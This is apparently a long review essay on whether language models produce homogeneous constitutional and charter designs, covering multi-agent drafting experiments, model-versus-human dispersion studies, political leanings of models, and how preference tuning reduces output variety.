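Ricaud and Galushko used embeddings to measure how original the clauses were, comparing each one with two collections of human law. The first contained the 187 national constitutions and three human rights instruments, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The second contained five texts on digital rights and AI regulation, including the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR.

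Ricaud and Galushko cut each collection into passages of about 40 words. A clause's distance from a collection is its average distance from the five closest passages. In an invented example, if the five closest constitutional passages are 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 away, the clause's distance from human constitutions is 0.40. To judge whether a distance is large, the researchers scored each collection's own passages in the same way. If 95 percent of the constitutional passages scored below 0.38, a clause at 0.40 would be more unusual than nearly all of them.

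This measures novelty, which can be high when variety is low. Forty identical drafts about encrypting agents' memories would all be far from every national constitution, but their dispersion would be zero. Drafts copied from 40 different national constitutions would vary as much as the originals, with almost no novelty. Ricaud and Galushko have published their drafts, so a researcher could calculate the dispersion. Dividing it by the dispersion of national constitutions would still give a misleading ratio, because it would compare short bills of rights for software agents with the founding laws of states.

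Most of the clauses were recombinations that put familiar legal ideas into technical vocabulary. One draft applies labor law to agents by giving them the right to form "collective bargaining units". Another gives every agent an encrypted space to which only that agent holds the keys. This clause is far from national constitutions but close to digital-rights law, and Ricaud and Galushko read it as a version of the privacy of the home. A clause that creates an elected ombudsman for vulnerable agents is closer to constitutions than to digital-rights law, because constitutions often set up offices and digital-rights texts rarely do.

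Only one of the 627 clauses was extremely far from both collections. It lets an agent use at most 2 percent of its computing allowance per day to copy itself, and requires approval from a 70 percent quorum of "resource-stewards" for anything beyond routine maintenance. Even this clause combines two ordinary legal devices, a quota and a licensing rule.

The measure has two weaknesses. Embeddings reflect vocabulary as well as ideas, as Ricaud and Galushko acknowledge, so a mention of cryptographic keys moves a clause away from the constitutions even if the rule itself is old. Also, the Digital Rights Expert could consult two of the texts in the digital-rights collection, a European declaration and a UN compact, so some of the closeness to digital-rights law comes from the experiment's set-up.

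### Variety where precedent is thin

Ricaud and Galushko then read the clauses on four topics closely, looking for signs of genuinely new law. The table gives their assessments.

| Topic | Position relative to human law | Variety among clauses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-modification | Farthest of the four from constitutions | Little | No line between learning and rewriting one's goals |
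| Inspection and privacy | Close to constitutions | Wide | No new legal concept |
| Consent to modification | Close to digital-rights law | Wide | No rule on whether consent survives the change |
| Termination | In the middle | Little | Often no judge, test or remedy |

They conclude that the drafts vary more on topics where there is more human material to recombine. The clauses on privacy and transparency, which have a long legal history, cover many cases and mechanisms. Most of the drafts adopted the same simple rule on self-modification, which has almost no legal history. If this holds more widely, models would offer the fewest alternatives on questions where human drafters have the least to copy from.

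The researchers based this conclusion on only four topics, which they selected as potentially original, and they judged variety by reading the clauses rather than measuring it. The conclusion also fits the topic of termination poorly. Human constitutions contain detailed precedents for taking away a person's life or liberty, including tribunals, standards of proof and appeals, so the models had plenty to recombine, but their termination clauses still varied little.

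The drafts are also least specific about termination. They address it in 86 clauses across 38 of the 40 drafts, more than any other act, but only 18 of those clauses specify who may terminate an agent. Another 27 require "due process", "adjudication" or a judicial process without naming an adjudicator. About two-fifths set no standard except that termination must not be "arbitrary", and only 10 drafts provide any remedy, such as reinstatement or compensation.

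Hollow clauses like these complicate any count of institutional features. If two drafts both require due process and neither creates a court, a checklist will show two agreements, one on due process and one on the absence of a court. The drafts will look very similar, although both leave out a choice that a community would eventually have to make. As Ricaud and Galushko point out, the format may be partly responsible. The debate and its instructions may have left little room for adjudicators and remedies on any subject.

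Consent clauses appear in 35 drafts, and one by Mistral reproduces the GDPR's definition of consent almost word for word. Several require an agent's consent before anyone returns it to an earlier state or merges it with another agent. Human consent law assumes that the person who agrees still exists afterward, which may not be true of a merged or rewritten agent. No clause addresses whether the resulting agent is bound by what the earlier one accepted.

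### What the debate changed

An assembly of opposed characters might produce more varied constitutions than a single request, but Ricaud and Galushko have no single-request drafts to test this. They did examine what the debate added to the opening proposals. Only about half of the final material closely resembled those proposals, so the Secretary did more than select from them.

In a cleaner test, an outside model wrote two constitutions for each session, one from the opening proposals alone and one from the debate. A second outside model then did the same. The debate shifted the emphasis modestly, though by more than chance. Clauses on non-discrimination rose from 4.2 to 6.9 percent of the total. Clauses on transparency fell from 14.3 to 11.5 percent and those on governance from 7.9 to 5.9 percent, shrinking the already small institutional part of the drafts.

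Ricaud and Galushko compared clauses from the beginning and end of the debate and found no significant change in their average distance from human law or in their spread. They regard this as normal for a debate, which is meant to find common ground. The result suggests that adding rounds of discussion among characters played by one model does not reliably produce more original rules.

The Hegemon also made no detectable difference to the mix of themes in the drafts. In the Mistral and Elephant sessions, the character failed from the start, making cooperative proposals and then voting for every provision. Z-AI's Hegemon did oppose the others, voting against 94 percent of provisions, but the drafts from those sessions showed no effect either.

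The procedure helps to explain this, because the vote came after the Secretary had written the text, and one opponent among six voters could not have defeated a provision. The Hegemon could influence a draft only through its proposals and arguments, which the Secretary had to weigh against those of five others. The result shows that one outnumbered dissenter had no visible effect on the text under these rules. An authoritarian majority, or a different assigned role for the Secretary, might have produced a different text.

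### Groups of one model and groups of many

Ricaud and Galushko suggest combining several models so that one can make up for another's blind spots. All of their sessions used a single model, but an earlier experiment compared single-model groups with mixed ones. In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) had ten open models propose laws for four invented cases about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every participant proposed a rule, justified it and voted for one proposal. A winning proposal earned ten points. The single-model groups consisted of five copies of one model, and the mixed groups contained all ten models.

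The researchers used language models to label the main legal theme of each proposal and justification. Fairness and legality were the dominant themes throughout. In the mixed groups, fairness accounted for roughly 40 to 60 percent of the labels and legality for another 15 to 25 percent. In the single-model groups, fairness was often the main theme in more than 70 percent of the proposals. The mixed groups also adapted their reasoning more to each case. Harm was the main theme in 30 to 40 percent of their reasoning about the car collision, but it rarely exceeded 15 percent in any case in the single-model groups.

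This is only suggestive evidence that mixing models widens the range. Each single-model group played each case once, so Hota and Jokinen ran no significance tests on those groups. The mixed groups were also twice as large, and their size alone could have exposed participants to more arguments. Most importantly, the labels describe broad themes, not the content of the rules. Hota and Jokinen say they have not yet tested whether the proposals are distinct or "merely rephrase similar solutions".

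### A Louisiana dialogue and public roundtables

People have also published their own attempts, outside of experiments, to get constitutional designs from models. These cases are too few and too uncontrolled to establish how common any result is, but they illustrate mechanisms that the experiments did not test.

A model may refuse to draft the constitution a user requests. Green, a scholar of law and religion, describes one such case in *The Ethical Spirit of AI Constitutionalism* (2025). In April 2024, when Louisiana's governor was talking about a new state constitution, she pretended to want one with a strong executive, a less independent judiciary, and narrower rights on abortion and voting, and asked ChatGPT to draft it. ChatGPT declined, citing its ethical guidelines. She then asked for an openly authoritarian constitution that also covered policing and guns, and after that for one without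 the word "authoritarian". ChatGPT's replies became shorter each time and upheld human rights and the separation of powers throughout.

A user can override a model's default design by specifying something else, as the town's resident could by insisting on an elected mayor. This doesn't work for designs the model refuses to draft. Many people would welcome a refusal when the design is authoritarian, but it means that some of the uniformity among drafts may be deliberate developer policy.

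The limit also varied. When Green entered her first request twice in June 2025, she got two different answers. One stressed constitutional limits on the strong executive. The other described its draft as matching her request, including the restricted rights, but added that this was not an endorsement of that model of government. ChatGPT still declined to write the openly authoritarian version, but offered to help if it was for an exercise in political theory.

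The company Opper runs public roundtables in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and then respond again. Opper's *AI Roundtable Open Debate* asked six models which system of government would best suit a diverse and technologically advanced continent. All six chose some form of federalism. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both cited this agreement as a sign that the design was robust. But similar training data could also explain it, and the wording of the question favored federalism by asking for both "sovereignty" and "unity" on a diverse continent.

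The six models differed more on how citizens should participate in government. Grok 4.20 proposed direct digital votes on legislation. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed liquid democracy, in which people can vote on an issue themselves or lend their vote to a delegate and take it back at any time. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 recommended elected representatives. Mistral Large added liquid democracy to its proposal after reading Gemini's answer, so here the discussion made two designs more alike.

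Two further sessions, both published as Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, asked for a political system "superior to democracy". In one, the proposals drew on many of the same ingredients, including rule by experts, citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, policy evaluation by AI, and laws that expire unless renewed. The models still did not agree on a design, evidently because they disagreed about how to combine these ingredients, and the final vote was 3–1–1. The other session asked the same six models nearly the same question and ended 2–2–1–1.

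Because the two sessions were so similar, they also give some indication of how stable a model's proposals are. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed "Adaptive Meritocratic Democracy" both times, with extra voting weight for citizens who demonstrate competence. GPT-5.4 defended government by screened experts in place of elections in one session and liquid democracy in the other, though it had rejected liquid democracy as a central principle in the debate about the continent. The changes in wording, the other models' answers or chance could have produced that shift.

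## Models and people given the same open-ended task

The simulated assemblies and roundtables had no human members, so they cannot show whether people given the same instructions would have produced more varied rules. National constitutions cannot provide a matched human baseline either. Some studies outside constitutional drafting do, because they give models and people the same task, but the tasks are very different from writing a charter. Participants listed uses for a hammer, answered ordinary chatbot questions, or judged how long a police stop should last.

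### Adding the human answers

Jiang and colleagues, who found that models gave similar answers to real chatbot requests, also tested how distinct the models were from one another. For each request, they pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 that were most alike. On average, these 50 came from about eight models. If every model had its own way of answering, they would all have come from one model. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, they would have come from about 22, as Schaeffer and colleagues calculate. The result is between these two figures, somewhat closer to the one expected for distinct models.

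Some models' answers matched word for word. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people also give identical answers when a prompt has an obvious reply, but Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison.

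The two teams also disagree about the metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained 2,150 of the original team's answers and had a language model label each comparison. Rivers appeared in 90.2 percent of the answers and weaving in 3.3 percent, and there were many rarer comparisons. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample, most of the rare comparisons appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. A charter has to commit to one design, so a model's drafts may never include alternatives that it would mention in a list.

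*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and models' answers to 390 prompts in 13 languages. The prompts came from a public collection in which about three volunteers had answered each one, and 23 models then answered each prompt 50 times. Answers from two different people had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models and 0.857 for two answers from the same model. Switching models therefore gave more variety than asking the same model again, but less than asking another person.

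In 245 of the 253 pairs of models, the two models' answers were more alike than people's answers were. The eight exceptions all involved very small models that produced incoherent text in some languages. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared 102 people with seven models from seven developers on three standard creativity tests. The tasks were to list unusual uses of an object such as a fork, write a chain of 20 words in which each prompts the next, and name ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The models' individual answers were about as original as people's, but as a set they were much less varied on all three tests. The published version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), reaches the same conclusion.

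Shared phrasing could have produced this result even if the ideas varied. In the test of unusual uses, the models at first wrote longer phrases than people did. Wenger and Kenett reworded the prompt to make the lengths more similar, then repeated the comparison with only one-word answers. The models' answers were still more alike than people's, but the gap fell from 0.28 to 0.14.

Since distance is 1 minus similarity, both studies' averages convert into dispersion ratios:

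| Study | Task and comparison | Model dispersion | Human dispersion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and Kenett | Unusual uses, different models | 0.459 | 0.738 | 0.62 |
| Wenger and Kenett | Unusual uses, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 | 0.83 |
| Wenger and Kenett | Word chain, different models | 0.534 | 0.835 | 0.64 |
| Wenger and Kenett | Unrelated words, different models | 0.665 | 0.819 | 0.81 |
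| Davey and colleagues | Chat prompts, different models | 0.250 | 0.343 | 0.73 |
| Davey and colleagues | Chat prompts, one model repeated | 0.143 | 0.343 | 0.42 |
| Davey and colleagues | The same, by shared strings of characters | 0.725 | 0.867 | 0.84 |

Every ratio is below 1, but how far below depends heavily on the measure. The last two rows describe the same answers from one model, which are 42 percent as spread out as people's when measured by embedding distance and 84 percent as spread out when measured by overlap in four-character strings. The second figure is higher partly because almost any two texts share few such strings. A study of charters that used only one of these measures could make models look either far less varied than people or nearly as varied.

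Answer length is a less likely explanation. The models' answers to the chat prompts were about four times as long as the volunteers', but the gap between one model and different people barely changed when Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters.

Wenger and Kenett also tried to get more varied answers from the models. Telling them to be as novel and bold as possible, and promising $200 for the highest score, raised dispersion on the uses test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human 0.738. Choosing models from different companies made almost no difference. On a longer list of objects, dispersion was 0.441 for five of Meta's Llama models and 0.445 for the seven unrelated models.

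### Judgments about reasonable rules

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions to 500 people and 26 models. Each question asked for a quantity, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home. About half the people gave the amount they considered legally reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they considered ideal. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the researchers compared the models' answers with those of the first group.

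The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the 25 questions, and the models' answers were usually closer together. Most models set the landlord's notice at exactly 24 hours. At least half of the model answers set the price of a permit to demonstrate in a public park at exactly $50, while the typical human answer was $75 away from the human median.

But the models' answers were not always more uniform than people's. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco report the median distance from the middle answer for 22 of the questions. It was smaller for models than for people on 13, the same on four and larger on five. The clearest exception was the question of how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation, where the median distance was 60 days for models and eight for people.

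The models' median answer to that question was also higher, at 90 days compared with 10 for people. The models also allowed employers longer non-compete restrictions, with a median of 12 months compared with six for people. The researchers see a tendency to favor governments and corporations, although they call for more research to confirm it. A dispersion ratio would not detect such a tendency, because model-written charters could vary as much as human ones and still give officials more power on average.

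The design limits what the study can show about homogenization. The tests of spread pool repeated answers from one model with answers from other models, so they do not separate similarity within a model from similarity between models. The prompt also told the models to give a number without any reasoning, whereas a model drafting a charter can weigh the options first. Still, charters contain many numbers of this kind, including notice periods, fees and terms of office. If the models set terms of office as they set the landlord's notice, many towns would get the same term.

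### Designing a government for Mars

The closest human counterpart to drafting a charter is a survey experiment by Schwaiger, Rieker and colleagues in *Designing Future Governance on Mars and Earth*. They asked 5,000 people in the United States and 5,000 in Germany to design their ideal system of government. Respondents started from nothing in the Mars setting and redesigned their own country's system in the Earth setting.

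Respondents answered survey questions rather than writing rules. A constant-sum question had them divide a fixed amount of decision-making power among four models of government: elected representatives, participation by citizens, experts, and an assertive leader. The survey also used conjoint analysis, in which people typically choose between packages of features and researchers then estimate how much each feature influenced their choices.

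According to *Reimagining Governance on Mars and Earth*, people strongly preferred mixed systems that distribute decisions among several actors. When asked to divide a fixed total of power among four governance models, 93 percent gave some to at least two, and most gave some to all four. For Mars, people shifted slightly away from elected representatives toward citizens and experts, and their preference for strong oversight was even stronger than for Earth. In both countries, people's ideal systems differed greatly from existing institutions.

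In the Opper roundtables, models asked for something "superior to democracy" proposed combinations of expert rule and citizens' assemblies. Many ordinary people also want a mixture of experts and citizens, so these proposals are weak evidence of a default specific to models.

Two people can both favor a mixed system but disagree about how much weight each group should get. One might divide 100 points 40–30–20–10 among representatives, citizens, experts and a leader, while another divides them 10–20–30–40. Turning one answer into the other would mean moving 40 points. The average preferences and the 93 percent figure therefore don't show how widely people's answers to this question vary.

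Researchers could give models the same survey almost unchanged. They might ask ten models from different developers the Mars question 100 times each, in a new conversation every time. They could then calculate the average point difference between repeated answers from one model, between answers from different models, and between answers from people in the same country. The resulting dispersion ratios would not depend on embeddings. For the Earth setting, the prompt would name the country. Comparing the two settings would show whether models' answers shift toward citizens and experts in the Mars setting, as people's do, and whether starting from a real country makes the models' answers more varied.

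Comparisons of models and people should cover dispersion as well as averages. A model that always gave the average human answer would look perfectly representative on averages alone, but its answers would not vary. If 500 towns followed its advice, they would all adopt the same compromise, even if few of their residents had chosen it.

The experiment would also need a written stage, because a share of power does not specify a rule. People and models could each turn their allocation into a one-page charter, and researchers could code how it selects experts, what citizens vote on and who can remove officials. The survey's wider research project has already collected some free text. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* describes a survey of 2,632 people in Germany and 2,637 in the United States that included an open-ended question about what democracy means. University of Stuttgart's *Deliberative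 co-creation* sets out plans for 600 to 800 randomly selected citizens in each of Germany, the United States and India to design democratic systems together. Those groups' designs would be a better comparison for drafts that models produce through discussion, since people who deliberate may also converge.

### Shared ideas or shared wording?

Qiu and colleagues found shared meaning but varied wording, which seems to be the opposite of what Burtch found in programmers' code.

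Qiu and colleagues score the similarity between models on a scale where 1 means two models' answers are as alike as two answers from one model, and 0 means they are no more alike than random pairs of answers. The 18 models scored 0.905 on embedding distance but 0.341 on BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words. They differed most in how they opened and closed their answers, with scores of 0.115 and 0.101. These scores compare models only with one another, so they don't show whether people's answers would be more varied.

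Embeddings can also hide differences in content. Qiu and colleagues had eight people rate the similarity of 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings for meaning and 0.140 with the ratings for form, the latter too weak to distinguish from zero. A method that matches the two answers sentence by sentence had a correlation of 0.606 with the ratings for meaning. One pair scored 0.852 on embedding similarity, but the raters gave it two out of five for overall similarity.

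The size of the trend over time depends on the task as well as the measure. Patel and colleagues found that the average embedding distance between different providers' models on the unusual-uses test fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the most recent. On real chatbot requests, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Qiu and colleagues found a similar fall of 10 percent between 2024 and 2026, but the sentence-by-sentence distance between models rose by 9.6 percent in the same period. Models may increasingly discuss the same general topics while making somewhat different points about them.

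Sentence matching would still be too coarse for comparing charters. It applies the same embedding model to each sentence, so a sentence requiring the mayor to seek the council's "advice" would probably score as nearly the same as one requiring the mayor to obtain its "consent".

Burtch checked that his two measures distinguished similarity in text from similarity in approach by building test programs that combined five modeling methods with five ways of naming variables. Programs with the same variable names scored as more similar on the text measure, and programs with the same modeling method scored as more similar on the embedding measure. To rule out an influx of new programmers as the cause, he then looked only at contestants who had taken part before ChatGPT's release. Their code still became more similar in text but not in approach.

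Less reassuringly, Burtch found that contests with more AI-written code, judging by the style of the comments, had more similar submissions on both measures, although the link was about half as strong for approach. His embeddings also give a single overall score, so they could miss convergence in the details of a method.

Differences in how much people delegated to the models probably explain much of the apparent conflict. Qiu and colleagues left every choice about an answer to the models, while Burtch's contestants could delegate only the routine code. Burtch found no convergence in the calls to machine-learning algorithms, which contestants probably choose deliberately.

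The tasks differed too. A programming contest scores every submission and rewards people who improve on the common approach, whereas a chatbot request usually has no such reward. Qiu and colleagues compared models with one another, while Burtch compared people's work before and after AI assistants arrived. People's code could become more alike even if each assistant had its own recognizable style, because a few such styles would replace thousands of individual ones.

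If five residents each ask a model to draft a town charter and give it only the town's name, the results of Qiu and colleagues suggest that the charters will have similar designs in different words, each with its model's characteristic opening and layout. If each resident insists on a different form of government, Burtch's explanation suggests that the designs will differ but share many routine provisions. Researchers could test this by specifying zero, three or ten features in the request and measuring how similar the drafts are on the features left open.

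Routine provisions matter more in a charter than in a program. Programmers generally think it doesn't matter whether a starting number is 42, but a quorum of four instead of five can decide whether a council's vote is valid. A charter committee also has no leaderboard to show that an unusual design works better. Burtch expects approaches to converge when users let the model choose the approach or believe its choices are better than their own. Volunteers writing their first charter seem more likely to do so than competitive programmers.

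### From these tasks to institutions

In the same-task studies, different models gave less varied answers than different people, even when both had the same prompt. This weakens the objection that models look uniform only because researchers compare their output with texts from different countries and centuries. It is reasonable to expect the same of charters when the request leaves everything to the model. But neither Wenger and Kenett nor Davey and colleagues tested the strongest current models, so the ratios may have changed.

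The ratios in the table are also poor estimates for charters. The creativity tests reward original answers, which should make people's answers especially varied, but people who write charters often copy a template. Because this makes human charters less varied, the ratio for charters could be closer to 1 than in the creativity tests. It could also be lower, because a charter is much longer than a list of uses for a fork and gives a model many more choices to fill with defaults.

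None of these studies coded institutional features. The legal questions come closest, and their results varied widely by question. The models nearly all agreed on a landlord's notice but disagreed more than people did about detention. Charter drafts may be as uneven, so researchers would need to calculate a separate ratio for each feature. An overall average could combine a council size on which every model agrees with a procedure for removing the mayor on which models differ more than people do.

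## Training data and preference tuning as causes

Answers from different models vary less than answers from different people, but the comparisons that show this do not explain why. A model might keep proposing the same charter because its training text contains few other kinds, or because later training made it favor the usual answer. Adding more varied charters to the training text could help in the first case but would achieve little in the second.

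Two kinds of comparison can separate these causes. The first is between a base model and its tuned version, which share the same pretraining text, so any difference in variety comes from tuning. The second is between models tuned the same way but pretrained on different text, where a difference points to the text as the cause. The second comparison is rare because pretraining is expensive and many developers do not publish their pretraining data, so most of the evidence on training data is indirect.

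### Overlapping training data

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco offer several possible explanations for the uniform answers in their study of legal judgments, but they did not test them. They suggest that many leading models learn from overlapping collections of web text, especially ones derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They also point to similar model designs, the common goal of next-token prediction and overlapping tuning procedures.

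Overlapping training data could explain why different models resemble one another, but not why one model's drafts vary so little. Models trained on the same thousand charters could still write a different one each time. Prediction alone does not remove variety, because a perfect predictor sampled at a temperature of 1 would reproduce the frequencies in its training text. If 40 percent of the training charters provided for a hired manager, so would about 40 percent of its drafts. Real models learn rare patterns less well than common ones, and low temperatures and top-p cutoffs then remove from the drafts some of the rare patterns they did learn.

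Web text also overrepresents famous constitutions. Suppose the training text contains 990 copies of one famous constitution and ten copies each of 99 others. A model that imitates a randomly chosen copy for each draft will imitate the famous one half the time, and two of its drafts will have the same source about 25 percent of the time. If every constitution appeared equally often, the figure would be 1 percent. Developers usually remove exact duplicates, but famous texts also appear more often in commentary, textbooks and quotations.

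Sourati and colleagues argue that this kind of narrowing moves toward the norms of wealthy, English-speaking populations, not a neutral midpoint. The imbalance could grow if many towns adopted a model's default charter and those charters became training text for later models.

Models from several regions share a broadly democratic outlook, at least in English. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) tested five American models, two Chinese ones and one European one on the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire that measures authoritarian attitudes. One of its 30 statements is that obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues for children to learn. In English, most models scored below 3.5, the midpoint of a scale from 1 (least authoritarian) to 6 (most authoritarian). Scores were higher in Mandarin.

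This pattern could come from shared English-language training text or from developers tuning their models towards similar values. The questionnaire also measures attitudes rather than institutional choices, so someone who rejects every authoritarian statement on it could still favor either presidential or cabinet government, and either one legislative chamber or two.

### Chinese and Western models in one political space

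If training text or its developers' values shape a model's politics, Chinese and Western models should differ politically. The results of the two largest comparisons seem to conflict on whether they do.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favorable its own description was. Western models were relatively positive about people associated with human rights, equality and peace. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favorable to progressive figures than xAI's Grok was.

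Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found no such division. The study gave 66 models from five countries a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, in German, and compared their answers to 67 policy questions with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. All the models fell in one narrow region left of the parliamentary center, and a model's country of origin did not predict its position (p = 0.872). Average agreement among the leading models of 19 families was 92.3 percent, compared with 88.6 percent among politicians in the same party.

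Much of the conflict comes from the measurements. Before comparing regions, Buyl and colleagues subtracted the average score for each topic, which removes whatever all the models have in common. Suppose Western models rate human rights activists at 0.90 on average and Chinese models at 0.84. After the subtraction, the two groups appear on opposite sides of zero, although both rate the activists highly. Barmettler's agreement score keeps the common part and would show the groups as nearly identical. The studies also cover different topics, and a Chinese developer has more reason to influence what a model writes about Hong Kong than how it answers a question about a Swiss minimum wage.

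The models agreed less when Barmettler asked them to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. When asked in German, Grok voted yes on 6 percent of the proposals and Llama on 65 percent. Grok and Mistral rejected most proposals, whether progressive or conservative. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes, although only eight models gave enough answers to analyze. Because a charter consists of specific rules, the referendum votes are probably a better guide than the questionnaire to how models would draft one. Two models could both endorse citizen participation on a questionnaire but disagree about whether 5 percent of voters should be able to force a referendum.

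Barmettler argues that the similarity between Chinese and Western models' answers to the questionnaire counts against pretraining data as its cause, and considers preference tuning the leading candidate. But this assumes that the two groups learned from different text. If both learned largely from Common Crawl, the training-data explanation would also predict similar answers. Asking every question in German may also have led all the models to draw on the same German-language debates.

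*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) gives clearer evidence about where national differences come from by comparing seven pairs of base and tuned models from American, French and Chinese developers. Each model read about an incident between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and the order of the answers to cancel out other influences.

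Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Tuning then moved six of the seven models in the direction one would expect from the developer's country. Western models became less favorable to China, and most Chinese models became more favorable. The exception was Yi, a Chinese model that became slightly less favorable to China. The largest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which was roughly even-handed before tuning and favored China by odds of about 18 to 1 afterward.

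Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly on China's side, so the evidence for a strong national loyalty rests mostly on one model. The six-out-of-seven result could also be due to chance (p = 0.125), although a test that accounts for the size of the changes is significant (p = 0.032). All the models were small, and Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may have leanings that a forced choice does not reveal.

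Tuning can make different companies' models less alike. This matters for homogenization because the charters drafted by one company's models could become more similar to each other while differing more from those drafted by competitors' models. That would fit Ricaud and Galushko's finding that each model family returned to its own emphases in session after session.

### How tuning changes variety

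In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested whether preference tuning reduces the variety of a single model's answers. They used five pairs of small models to simulate populations, either by raising the temperature or by putting different text before the question, such as a description of a person's age, job and hometown. In one task, each simulated person twice named the color they associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk".

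Asking each respondent the same question twice distinguishes real disagreement from noise. If one person's two answers differ as much as two people's answers do, everyone is effectively drawing at random from the same set of associations. Similarly, a model drafting charters could propose five, seven or nine council members at random without representing different views of how large a council should be. On a measure of real disagreement, people scored 15.82 and every model scored lower. Preference tuning lowered the models' scores by about another 0.5.

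The other task asked, for example, whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, with similar questions about American politicians. Murthy and colleagues then estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each animal or politician. For people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference tuning lowered the models' probability by 0.08 on average, though the two Gemma models were an exception in some settings. Unlike people, the models generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals. The researchers speculate that this is because developers pay special attention to political subjects during tuning.

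These experiments provide limited evidence about base models. Four of the five pairs compared a preference-tuned model with one that had already gone through instruction tuning, which is training on examples of good answers. The fifth included a true base model, Llama 2, but it gave so many invalid answers that the researchers left it out of both tasks. The effect of preference tuning on the color task was also small compared with the human score, so most of the gap between models and people probably had another cause.

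Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, followed one model through the whole process. They had successive versions of Tulu 3, a model with 70 billion parameters, continue poems, and measured diversity as the average embedding distance between the results:

| Version | Diversity | Share of the base model's diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% | 100% |
| After instruction tuning | 20.8% | 46% |
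| After preference tuning | 10.8% | 24% |

Each stage cut diversity by roughly half, so preference tuning was not the only cause. Some of the base model's variety may also have been incoherence, which is not worth restoring.

Instruction tuning does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's output can start out less or more varied than the text it should imitate, and that training on examples can correct both errors. The result depends on the model and the examples. Preference tuning reduces variety more consistently. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that it often concentrates probability on a few preferred answers, but also lists methods that counteract this, such as keeping good but rare answers in the training data.

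Another result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that tuned models retain more variety than appears in their answers. When asked to name a US state, models mostly gave one of a few, such as California or Texas. But when the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states along with their probabilities, the distribution was close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text. A model that always proposes a council and a manager may likewise have learned many other designs.

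### Why raters' tastes can narrow the range

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the loss of variety to the people who rate answers during preference tuning. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer what is familiar and easy to process. If raters give typical text slightly higher marks than equally good but unusual text, tuning will teach the model to write typical text.

To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a collection of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. The researchers measured an answer's typicality by the probability a base model gave it. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied the odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the base model.

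In four other collections of ratings, raters also preferred the more typical answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because most of those collections lack separate ratings for correctness, so raters may have preferred the typical answers because they were better. In one collection, the ratings came from GPT-4 rather than people.

The effect of such a preference on a tuned model follows from a short derivation. Let *p* be the probability that the base model gives an answer, *u* the answer's true quality, and α the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. The reward for the answer is then

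*r* = *u* + α log *p*.

Preference tuning seeks new probabilities, *q*, that give a high average reward, *r*, while staying close to the base model's probabilities, *p*. A constant, β, sets the penalty for moving away from *p*. The optimal *q* is proportional to *p* × exp(*r*/β).

Substituting the reward splits the exponential into two factors. One is exp(*u*/β), which depends only on quality. The other is exp((α/β) log *p*), which equals *p* raised to the power α/β. Multiplying that by the *p* already in the solution gives

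*q* is proportional to *p*^γ × exp(*u*/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

With no preference for typical text, α is 0 and γ is 1, so only quality changes the odds. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which increases the advantage of already common answers. When all answers are equally good, the quality factor cancels and *q* is proportional to *p*^γ. This is the earlier temperature formula with a temperature of 1/γ, applied to whole answers instead of single tokens.

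Suppose a base model proposes three equally good forms of government with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and γ is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.160. Dividing each by the total gives the tuned probabilities:

| Form of government | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Council and hired manager | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Elected mayor and council | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Town meeting | 0.20 | 0.05 |
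| Chance that two drafts agree | 0.38 | 0.64 |

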